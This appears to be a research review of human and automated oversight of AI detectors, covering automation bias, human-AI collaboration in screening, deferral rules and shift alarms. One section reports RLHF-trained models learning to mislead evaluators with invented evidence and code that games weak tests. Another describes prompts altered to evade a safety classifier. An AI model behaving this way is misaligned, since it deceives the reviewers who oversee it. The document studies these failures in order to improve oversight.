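AI errors can still mislead people who know about AI's weaknesses. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI assessed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose advice contained serious planted errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice. The course didn't prevent this harm, but the trial can't show whether it reduced it, because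 every physician had taken the course.

Relying on a machine may also weaken the skills people need to check it. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found such growths in 28.4% of examinations before AI came into routine use, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. This is a single before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

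### Answers that persuade

A model can also mislead its reviewers because it has learned what they approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model fitted to people's ratings. They trained models to answer questions about long passages, using two reward models, and trained another model to write programs. They rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests, because human evaluators tended to rely on a few such tests.

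Evaluators then judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per question. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

| | Wrong answers approved, before and after training | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after training |
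|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Training the models barely changed how often they were right, but evaluators approved their answers more often afterward. The evaluators made no less effort, using the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the training and spending slightly longer on the programs after it.

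Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes started out supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed.

An automated detector also failed on the RLHF-trained programming model. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and it did little better than chance. A similar probe had achieved an AUROC of 0.993 on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs.

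However, the training was unusual in ways that probably encouraged misleading answers. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports that the code didn't give the reward models the passages they needed to check whether an answer was correct. The code also cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. A model trained this way could still learn to sound convincing when it couldn't find the right answer.

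Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but restored the full passages and used a newer language model. The language model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and removed them from the reward model's input, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had also cut off about a third of that model's prompts.

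They accept that rewarding human approval can encourage a model to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. The original experiment is still good evidence that people approve wrong answers when a model argues well for them, but it is much weaker evidence that ordinary training produces such a model.

### Too long or too difficult to check

Even before the training, the reading evaluators were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing between the two possible answers. They didn't have time to read everything. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, and reading that in three minutes would take more than 1,200 words a minute, several times a normal reading speed. The questions weren't beyond human ability, since other people had established the correct answers without a time limit.

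More time doesn't help if the reviewer lacks the knowledge to check an answer. In the programming task, people in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the full set used to decide whether a program worked averaged 34. Someone who doesn't know which unusual inputs might break a program can't easily write the missing tests. Automation bias makes this worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its answers become harder to verify, so they check least when they are least able to spot a mistake.

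### Which remedies work?

Planting known bad cases among the real ones is one of the best-supported ways to help people catch rare targets. Many countries require airports to do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and telling screeners afterwards that the threat wasn't real.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested planted targets on students searching for a T or an O among similar letters. In one experiment, planted targets raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no reliable increase in false alarms. But the researchers added 50 displays with planted targets to 150 ordinary ones, 30 of which had a target, so prevalence doubled from 20% to 40%. If 1 case in 1,000 were bad, reaching 40% would take about 665 planted cases for every 1,000 real ones.

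Planted cases also help only with the kinds of target they represent. When every planted target was the same letter, students got no better at finding the other target letter. This seriously limits the use of planted cases in monitoring for unfamiliar dangers, because nobody can plant a kind of case they haven't thought of.

Other remedies have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that planted cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Becker and colleagues also list several remedies that failed, such as making searchers wait before answering or showing them which parts of an image they hadn't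 looked at.

Rotating reviewers can prevent fatigue, but it can't make them better than they are at the start of a shift. In Anthropic's experiment, reviewers rotated this way would have caught about 17% of the dangerous commands.

To reduce automation bias, Sánchez suggests that clinicians form their own view before seeing the machine's suggestion, then investigate any disagreement. This would at least give them an independent opinion, but Sánchez presents it as part of a conceptual framework, not as a remedy with a measured effect.

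Pooling people's votes worked well on deepfakes and AI-written text. For rare targets, Becker and colleagues report conflicting results on whether having two people search reduces misses. The voting rule matters a lot when each person misses most of the bad cases. If three reviewers each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and their misses were unrelated, a majority vote would catch only 5%. Blocking a command whenever any reviewer objects would catch about 35%, but could produce up to three times as many false alarms as one reviewer. Tired reviewers who all expect safe commands will probably miss many of the same dangerous ones, so a second or third reviewer would add less than the 35% estimate implies.

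## How well have combinations of people and machines performed?

On average, people working with a machine do better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Some combinations have beaten both, mostly on tasks where people were already the better judges or where a rule gave each side the cases it handled best. The largest trials are in breast screening, where radiologists with AI have found more cancers than radiologists without it. In one trial, they did so with little more than half the readings. Few experiments have tested a combination on data unlike the detector's training data, and their results are mixed.

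### Four arrangements

The most common arrangement is advice, in which the machine gives a verdict and a person makes the final decision. In voting, the person and the machine judge each case separately and a fixed rule combines their verdicts. In sorting, the machine decides some cases and leaves the rest to people, or determines how many people review each case. In mutual checking, each side reviews cases the other has cleared, so a bad case gets through only if both miss it. Real systems often use several of these arrangements at once.

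A person and a machine show complementarity when they perform better together than either does alone. Suppose a person judges 70% of cases correctly, a machine 90%, and the person with the machine's advice 85%. The advice helps the person a lot, but an employer who cared only about accuracy would use the machine alone. Many studies can't test for complementarity because they don't measure the machine's performance by itself.

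### The average result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. All the experiments had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To put different tasks on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation of the scores

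The combinations did better than people alone, with a fairly large effect size (g = 0.64), but did a little worse than whichever of the person or machine was better alone (g = −0.23). Picking the better of two noisy scores makes the second comparison slightly too strict, but the results differed so much between kinds of experiment that the conditions matter more than the average.

| Kind of experiment | g, compared with the better party alone |
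|---|---|
| People alone beat the AI | 0.46 |
| The AI alone beat people | −0.54 |
| Participants created something, such as a text | 0.19 |
| Participants chose among fixed options | −0.27 |

The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance. Spotting fakes or tumours means choosing among fixed options, and combinations did worse on average at tasks of that kind. For detection, the important condition is therefore whether the person or the machine does better alone.

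Vaccaro and colleagues did not record whether the AI was working on familiar data, so their result doesn't establish that combinations do well under distribution shift, even though shift can push a detector's accuracy below people's. The experiments in which people beat the AI also had different tasks and participants from the others, so comparing them doesn't show what happens to one combination when its detector gets worse.

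In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average g was 0.22, but with so few results the true effect could easily be negative. The overall loss therefore mainly reflects how people perform with AI advice, and is weak evidence about sorting or mutual checking.

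Newer AI hasn't changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI, and pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. The combinations again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI alone, and in those the combinations did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35).

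Combinations that divided the work did better on both measures, though those experiments may also differ from the rest in other ways. The researchers checked only small samples of the data the agents extracted, so some of it may be wrong.

### When advice helps and when it misleads

One of the experiments in the 2024 review gave people advice from an AI that was equally accurate on two tasks.

| | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI's advice |
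|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, at least one of the two judges, person or AI, would be right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. People got most of the available benefit with birds, but with reviews they would have done better by always accepting the AI's verdict. Under the same assumption, the AI would be right in about 69% of its disagreements with people over reviews, so overruling it would usually be a mistake. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment over the AI's.

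People and machines have also done better together at detecting deepfakes. In two online experiments by Groh and colleagues, with 15,016 participants, people and a leading detector made different mistakes, and people who could see the detector's verdict did better than either alone. But when the verdict was wrong, it often made people less accurate than they were before seeing it.

The average benefit therefore depends on how often the detector is right. Suppose correct advice raises people's accuracy by 10 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 20. If the detector is right 80% of the time, the average gain is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4 points. If a new kind of fake reduces the detector's accuracy to 60%, the advice lowers people's accuracy by an average of 2 points, even though they respond to it as before. An overall gain like the one Groh and colleagues measured can't show that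 the advice would still help after such a shift.

People may not become more cautious when a detector gets worse. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people relied on a model more on out-of-distribution data, although it was less accurate there. The paper also cites Liu and colleagues, who argued that people and AI together are more plausibly able to outperform either alone on such data, because the AI's lead over people shrinks. Both could be true, since a weaker AI is easier to outperform but people still have to notice that it has become weaker.

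People can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. *Calibrating Reliance*, by Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, describes how clinicians sometimes trust AI too much and sometimes too little. Yet AI advice can work well in routine medicine. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study in which a single radiologist read each mammogram. Radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it, and recalls didn't change significantly.

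### What a vote can add

Voting avoids the problem of persuasion because people can judge without seeing the machine's verdict. But it helps only if the voters make different mistakes and none is much worse than the others.

Suppose that two people, each right about 80% of cases, vote with a machine and the majority decides. If all three make unrelated errors, both people are right in 64% of cases and the vote is right whatever the machine does. The two people disagree in 32% of cases, and then the machine decides. If the machine's accuracy is m, the accuracy of the vote is

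0.64 + 0.32m

| Machine alone | Each person alone | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 77% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 95% | 80% | 94% |

When two people who are each right 80% of the time vote with a machine, and the three make errors independently, the majority vote is more accurate than every voter only if the machine's accuracy is between 50% and about 94%. Below that range, either person alone is more accurate than the vote, and above it, the machine alone is. If all three are right 80% of the time but fail on the same cases, the vote is right only 80% of the time.

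A detector whose accuracy drops to near chance on unfamiliar data stops contributing to a vote. The deepfake results from Northwestern fit this. Adding the detectors' pooled judgments to people's pooled judgments helped on the standard benchmark but not on home videos.

When one person and one machine disagree, there is no majority, so a rule must set whether one flag is enough or both are needed. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* simulated both rules on past chest X-rays, using the separate verdicts of an AI and an emergency physician. When one flag was enough, the pair caught 90% of the abnormalities and wrongly flagged 10% of the normal cases. When both flags were needed, they caught 45% and wrongly flagged 0.5%. These figures imply that the AI and the physician, each working alone, caught an average of about 68% of the abnormalities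 and wrongly flagged about 5% of the normal cases.

Both rules reduce one kind of error but increase the other, as changing the AI's threshold would. Testing whether the physician's vote added anything would require lowering the AI's threshold until it also flagged 10% of normal cases, then checking whether it caught fewer than 90% of the abnormalities. A single set of results also can't show how either rule would perform on less familiar scans.

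### Sorting mammograms

Three studies have compared AI-assisted breast screening with the usual European practice, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned women to AI-assisted or standard screening, so the two groups should have been alike in other ways. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 105,915 women.

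Germany's PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues), was observational. It analysed 461,818 women's examinations, and radiologists chose for each one whether to use the AI. The third study, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), was a retrospective simulation. It applied a deferral system called CoDoC to old British mammograms and used the verdicts radiologists had given at the time.

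| | Cancers found, with AI and without | False alarms, with AI and without | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, randomised | 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women | 1.5% and 1.4% | 44% fewer |
| PRAIM, observational | 6.7 and 5.7 per 1,000 women | 3.1% and 3.3% | about the same |
| CoDoC, retrospective | 68.3% and 67.6% of cancers | 3.1% and 3.9% | 66% fewer |

The Swedish system combined sorting with advice. Commercial software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots on the riskier images, but radiologists were told to look at the marks only after reading the images themselves.

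Radiologists had instructions to recall every woman the software rated in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of this group. This kept false alarms down, although some of the dismissals may have been mistakes.

The gain in detection was 20% among the first 80,033 women, though Sánchez notes that this was not statistically significant. The gain rose to 29% in the whole trial, and Hernström and colleagues think the radiologists may have learned to work with the software and come to trust it more.

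The trial mainly measured how many cancers appeared between screenings, since these include the ones that screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. The true rate with AI could be from 35% lower to 18% higher than without it, so the trial shows that AI-assisted screening was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

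Counting cancers diagnosed between screenings, screening with AI caught 80.5% of all cancers and standard screening caught 73.8%. AI-assisted screening found 76 more cancers than standard screening, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed between screenings, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may have helped some women, while others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them.

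The trial didn't test complementarity, because no group of women was screened by AI alone. A Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD did test AI alone. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI plus one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

MASAI also did not measure its gain under distribution shift. It took place in one national programme, with one make of mammography machine and one AI product. The makers had set the software to give about a tenth of mammograms a score of 10, but only 7.2% received that score, so the women may have differed a little from those the makers expected. A larger drift towards fewer top scores would be dangerous in a system that sorts mammograms by score, because more women with cancer would have their mammograms read by only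 one person, with no warning that this was happening.

Good results on older images may not hold for current patients. Using older images, Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader with Google's software and estimated that screening would find 17.7% more cancers with 32% less reading time. But when the same software ran on images from current patients in London, it needed new thresholds within weeks.

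### Checking what the other side has cleared

In the German study, the software and the radiologists checked each other's work. The software tagged more than half of the examinations as normal, but radiologists still read them. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed an alert marking the suspicious area only after a radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious.

Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their assessments after 1,077 of them. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all the cancers found with AI support. Because radiologists judged each image before seeing an alert, the software couldn't influence their initial assessments.

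The human check on the software found much less. In the AI group, radiologists read 154,891 examinations tagged "normal" and recalled 1,905 of the women. Only 20 of them, about 1%, had cancer, compared with 38% of those recalled after an alert. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal", the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than with standard reading, instead of 17.6% higher, and radiologists would have had 57% less to read.

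The researchers measured the value of the human check while the software was working as intended, with thresholds set on data representative of German screening and the maker monitoring its output, so their result doesn't show that the check is nearly worthless. If a new mammography machine caused the software to tag more cancers as normal, the radiologists reading those examinations would be the ones who could notice.

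Radiologists who see the software's "normal" tags might also be less alert than they should be. Radiologists in the comparison group, who didn't see the tags, found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software had tagged as normal, nearly twice the rate in the AI group. Automation bias could explain this, but so could chance or the way radiologists chose which examinations to read with AI.

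That choice is the study's main weakness. Eisemann and colleagues learned from users during the study that some radiologists used the AI software to read the examinations it had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. Before adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers and 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women, compared with 6.0 and 38.4 in the comparison group. Adjusting for the software's predictions and for which radiologists read each examination widened the gap in cancers and removed the gap in recalls. The researchers tested the adjustment in several ways and found no sign of remaining bias, but the results depend on this adjustment far more than those of a randomised trial would. Bunk also works for Vara, which makes the software.

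Other projects have had software check examinations that two radiologists had already cleared. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) introduced such a check in stages and found 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 cases (*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*). Several of these researchers worked for the software's maker. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that ScreenTrustCAD also found that two radiologists plus AI did better than two radiologists alone. This use of AI saves no reading time, and the additional flags give radiologists more cases to discuss.

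### Combinations tested on unfamiliar data

CoDoC is one of the few combinations that researchers have tested on patients unlike those in the detector's training data. It is a small program that uses the detector's score for a case to either accept the detector's verdict or hand the case to clinicians. It learns which to do from past cases with a known diagnosis, by finding the range of scores in which clinicians were right more often than the detector.

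Dvijotham and colleagues tested a mammography detector on women from an American screening centre whose data had not been used to train it, and its accuracy fell. They did not change the detector, but fitted a new CoDoC rule to 8,783 examinations from the centre, 139 of which showed cancer. On other women from the same centre, the combination had a false positive rate 3.2 percentage points lower than the radiologists' and 4.9 points lower than the detector's, while catching about as many cancers. Radiologists had to read fewer than half of the examinations.

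This is complementarity under distribution shift, but it came after someone had noticed the shift and collected local cases with known diagnoses. The researchers report that as few as 40 local cases were enough for some gain. Still, the result doesn't show how the old rule would have performed during the detector's first weeks at the centre. The radiologists there could also look at three-dimensional scans, so part of their contribution may have come from better evidence rather than from coping better with unfamiliar images.

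The simulation also assumes that radiologists would give the same verdicts if CoDoC were in use. But cancer would be more common among the cases CoDoC passed to them than in their normal workload, which might make them more willing to report it.

CoDoC did not always help. The researchers also tested it with five commercial tuberculosis detectors on chest X-rays from Dhaka, Bangladesh, a site that none of the detectors had been trained on. All five were more accurate overall than the radiologists. Handing some cases to the radiologists still reduced the false positive rate of three detectors by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, so less accurate judges can improve the results if they are given the right cases.

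CoDoC did not improve on the two best detectors. To find out whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers let CoDoC learn from the test's own answers, but it still made almost no difference. The radiologists were not reliable enough to improve on these two detectors in any range of scores.

In content moderation, people can decide in advance which of a model's verdicts to trust, an approach Lai and colleagues call conditional delegation. They had reason to try it, because when they earlier let a model report toxic comments in a Reddit community, it raised so many false alarms that the moderators asked them to shut it down.

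In an experiment by Lai and colleagues, 240 online workers searched through comments, saw how a model classified them and chose keywords for which its classifications seemed reliable. The system then flagged a comment only if it contained one of the keywords and the model classified it as toxic. Lai and colleagues compared this with using the model alone and with a simpler method that many moderators already use, flagging every comment that contains a keyword. They tested one model trained on comments from the same community and another trained on different data.

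On the familiar data, the combination did better than either the model or the keywords alone. On the unfamiliar data, the workers' rules made the model's flags more accurate, but the keywords alone still did better. A model that no longer recognises toxic comments can't improve a list of keywords. If its flags were random, adding it to the keywords would reduce the number of comments flagged without changing the share that were toxic.

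The experiment measured how many flags were correct and how many comments they covered, but not how much toxic material the keywords missed. The workers also weren't moderators, and people who knew the community might have chosen better rules. Even so, the comparison is unusually direct, because the same arrangement produced complementarity on familiar data but not on unfamiliar data.

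## How should limited human review be divided?

A detector can check every case, but people have time to review only a few. They will catch the most bad cases today if they spend nearly all of that time on cases the detector flags. This is true even when a new kind of bad case has made the detector almost useless, so people who review only flagged cases may never learn that it has failed. They therefore also need to review some cases the detector passed, although they will find nothing wrong in most of them.

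Suppose a company screens 1,000,000 records a day for misconduct. Of these, 100 are bad. The staff can review 500, and any record they don't review goes through. The detector has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.04%, so it flags 60 bad records and about 400 innocent ones. Reviewers recognise 80% of the bad records they see, so they find 48.

Then a new kind of misconduct appears, and the detector's true positive rate drops to 10%. It now flags 10 bad records and the same 400 innocent ones. The reviewers find 8 of the bad records, and flawless reviewers would find only 10. The company might mistake this for good news, because it would see the same numbers of flags and finds if the detector still worked and misconduct had fallen from 100 cases a day to 17.

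### The rule for handing over a case

Let L be the cost of an error and c the cost of a review. For a particular case, let m be the chance that the machine gets it wrong and h the chance that the person does. If the machine decides, the expected cost is mL. If the person decides, it is hL + c. Handing the case over is cheaper when

mL − hL > c

In the example, letting a bad record through is an error. If a record has probability p of being bad, reviewing it lowers the chance of an error from p to 0.2p, ignoring innocent records that the reviewer wrongly reports. Review is worthwhile when 0.8pL > c, where L is the loss from missing a bad record and c is the cost of a review. If L is 1,000 times c, p has to be above 1 in 800.

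Before the new misconduct appears, about 1 in 8 flagged records is bad, compared with 1 in 25,000 unflagged ones. Afterwards, the figures are 1 in 41 and 1 in 11,000. Both times, the rule sends the flagged records to reviewers and lets the others through. That is the right choice for finding misconduct today, since a flagged record is still about 270 times as likely to be bad as an unflagged one. But the rule doesn't account for what the company might learn about its detector from a review.

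The rule goes back to research on machines that could refuse to answer. Chow described the best trade-off between errors and refusals in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). In Chow's model, every refusal carries the same penalty, and the machine should refuse when the expected penalty for answering is higher, as *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains. If the penalty for an error is ten times the penalty for a refusal, the machine should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

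A fixed penalty for handing a case to a person doesn't account for how good the person is at those cases. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. Their method, learning to defer, replaces the fixed penalty with the person's expected error on each case. They prove that the method reduces to using a fixed penalty when the person's expected error is the same on every case.

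Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train the classifier and the deferral rule together by making "hand over to a person" one of the model's possible answers. When all errors cost the same and review is free, the best rule is to hand over a case if the person is at least as likely to be right as the model. Joint training matters most when the model is too simple to learn everything. In one of their examples, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups. A simple model trained alone fits both groups badly, while one trained with the deferral rule can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one.

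Most organisations have a fixed number of reviewers, so they can rank cases by how much a person would improve on the machine and review them in that order until time runs out. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, tried this on photographs of the retina, which doctors check for damage caused by diabetes. Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5% and an algorithm alone had 4%. Dividing the images between them reduced it to 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the images, so doctors could skip many of the easy ones and several doctors could assess the others.

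### Why the rule fails under distribution shift

All these methods must estimate m and h from past cases. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule for a model that is already trained, and notes that simple versions based on the model's own scores can fail under distribution shift. If the model is confidently wrong about a new kind of case, its estimate of m is close to zero and the case isn't sent to a human reviewer. The deepfake detectors in the Northwestern study had this problem.

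Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced the same failure in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents a text. They then added random noise to the embeddings to imitate an update to the language model that leaves the old classifier in place. The classifier's AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.5, but its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. It was more than 80% confident in 72% of its errors, so if human reviewers had been sent only the cases below 80% confidence, they would not have seen most of the errors.

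The classifier's confidence depends on how far a comment lies from the boundary between toxic and harmless, so it can be just as confident after noise pushes a comment equally far onto the wrong side. The noise in this experiment may have been larger than it sounds, however. Sahoo and colleagues describe it as about 2% of the embedding's length, but their formula adds noise separately to each of the embedding's 896 numbers, which would bring the total to roughly 60%. A real update might do less damage, or a different kind.

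The estimate of h can also go out of date. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in a workshop, where the false positive rate was 17% in the early morning and 28% in the late morning. The paper's deferral rule takes account of whether the person's recent verdicts were right, and it did better than a rule that assumed constant accuracy. The tests used simulated people, some of whom followed the accuracy curves of real annotators. The method also assumes that the cases themselves don't change, and it needs someone to check whether the recent verdicts were right.

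Refitting the rule can fix it, as it did for the mammography system CoDoC at an American screening centre. But refitting requires recent cases with known answers, and a company that reviews only flagged records has no such answers for the unflagged ones.

### What random audits can show

A random audit gives every record the same chance of review, so the detector's blind spots can't affect which records are chosen. But it finds few bad records when they are rare. If the company used all 500 reviews this way, the sample would contain 0.05 bad records a day on average, and the reviewers would find one about every 25 days.

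Finding nothing is still informative. If a share r of all records is bad, the chance that n random records include no bad ones is

(1 − r)ⁿ

This is about 5% when r is 3/n, so after n checks without a find, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. For two language models that wrongly flagged none of 1,000 harmless prompts, this rule gives a limit of 0.3%. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) gives 0.37% because it uses a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance that the true rate is higher.

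If the company's reviewers checked 500 records and found no bad ones, the upper limit would be 0.6%, or 6,000 bad records a day. Because the reviewers miss one bad record in five, the limit rises to 7,500, which is 75 times the true number. To show that there are fewer than 100 bad records a day, they would have to check about 37,500 records without finding a bad one, which would take 75 days if they did nothing else.

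Random audits are much better at finding a large failure. Suppose the new misconduct affected 1% of all records and the detector passed nearly all of it. With 100 random audits a day, reviewers would have a 55% chance of finding a case on the first day and a more than 99% chance within a week.

These audits would cause reviewers to miss only a few more bad records. On a normal day the detector flags 460 records and reviewers can check 500, so 40 of the 100 audits would use spare capacity and the other 60 would replace reviews of flagged records. Reviewers would then find 42 bad records a day instead of 48. After the detector's true positive rate has dropped to 10%, they would find about 8 a day with or without the audits.

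### Choosing which unflagged records to read

Reviewers can find more misconduct by oversampling records that seem risky for reasons unrelated to the detector's score. Suppose new accounts produce 1% of the records but half of the misconduct that the detector now misses. Reviewers who check 100 records a day might then find a bad one about every three days if they sampled only new accounts, but about every four months if they sampled all records at random.

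Oversampling can still give a fair estimate of the total if every record has a known chance of selection and each bad record found is weighted by the number of records it represents. If reviewers read 50 of the 10,000 records from new accounts, each stands for 200. If they read another 50 from the remaining 990,000, each of those stands for 19,800, so a single find there would add almost 20,000 bad records to the estimate. The estimate is therefore correct on average but varies widely from day to day. Oversampling also depends on a good guess about where the risk is, and a new kind of misconduct may come from old accounts.

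Another option is to run a second detector that works differently and review what it flags. Suppose the second detector also flags 0.04% of innocent records and catches half of the bad ones the first misses. Together the two produce more flags than the staff can review, so the company has to choose which flags to review.

| How the company uses its 500 reviews | Finds per day, normally | Finds per day, after the new misconduct appears |
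|---|---|---|
| First detector's flags only | 48 | 8 |
| First detector's flags, then some of the second's | 50 | 15 |
| Random choice from all flags | 36 | 26 |
| Random choice from all records | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Choosing at random from all the flags more than triples the number of bad records reviewers find after the shift, but reduces it by a quarter on every normal day. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the first detector fails and how long the company would take to notice. The gain depends on the second detector making different mistakes from the first. If it caught only 10% of what the first one now misses, reviewers would find 9 or 10 bad records a day with either method of combining the flags.

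Leong tested a version of this idea in which a large gap between two classifiers' scores triggers a warning. The test used 49 prompts, nearly all of them harmful prompts altered until a classifier called DeBERTa scored them as safe. Comparing DeBERTa's scores with Llama Guard 3's flagged 37 of the prompts, and comparing them with those of another classifier, Text-Moderation, flagged 46. Together, the two comparisons flagged 48.

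Text-Moderation did best although it has the same architecture as DeBERTa. In this small study, whether the prompts had been tailored to the second classifier seemed to matter more than whether its design was different. Even when nobody has disguised the misconduct, two detectors could still share a blind spot, as the language-model judges from different companies did on safety questions.

Leong's threshold would produce too many warnings for the staff to review. It is set at a gap that 5% of unaltered prompts exceed, so a million records a day would produce 50,000 warnings, and the staff can review only 500. The company would need a far stricter threshold, and the study doesn't show how many of the altered prompts would still exceed it.

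### Alarms for distribution shift

An automatic alarm requires no human review until it goes off. Leong tested one on four safety classifiers, which score prompts for harm. Each test used 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or attempts to get around a chatbot's rules. The alarm compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference set from the start of the stream. For every possible score, it calculated the share of each set at or below that score. The largest difference between the two shares is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, and the alarm went off when this exceeded a threshold based on streams without a shift.

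In 694 of 800 tests (87%), the alarm went off after the change and stayed silent on a matching stream with no change. With the smaller window, it took about 40 prompts on average to go off. It eventually went off in every test, so all 106 failures were false alarms, either before the change or on the matching stream. The false alarm rate was between 2% and 9.5%, depending on the classifier.

Those rates are for streams of 500 harmless prompts. A million records contain 2,000 such streams, so at the same rates the company would get roughly 40 to 190 false alarms a day. It would have to raise the threshold, which would make the alarm less sensitive. Ordinary variety in the data also causes false alarms. When Leong used harmless prompts from several sources, including computer code and creative writing, one classifier's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold using the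 mixed prompts lowered it to 2.6%.

The changes in the main tests were also very large, since every prompt after the change was of the new kind. When Leong simulated a mix of new and ordinary prompts, the new ones had to make up about 20% of the stream before the alarm reliably detected them. Methods that add up small deviations over time could detect a share of 4%, after about 930 prompts. In the company's case, bad records are 0.01% of the total, 400 times less than that, so no alarm of this kind would detect them.

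An alarm based on a detector's scores can miss even a large change in the inputs if the change doesn't affect those scores. When Leong tested a set of altered prompts, most of which DeBERTa scored as safe, the alarm based on DeBERTa's own scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. Such an alarm would also miss misconduct that the company's detector scores as innocent.

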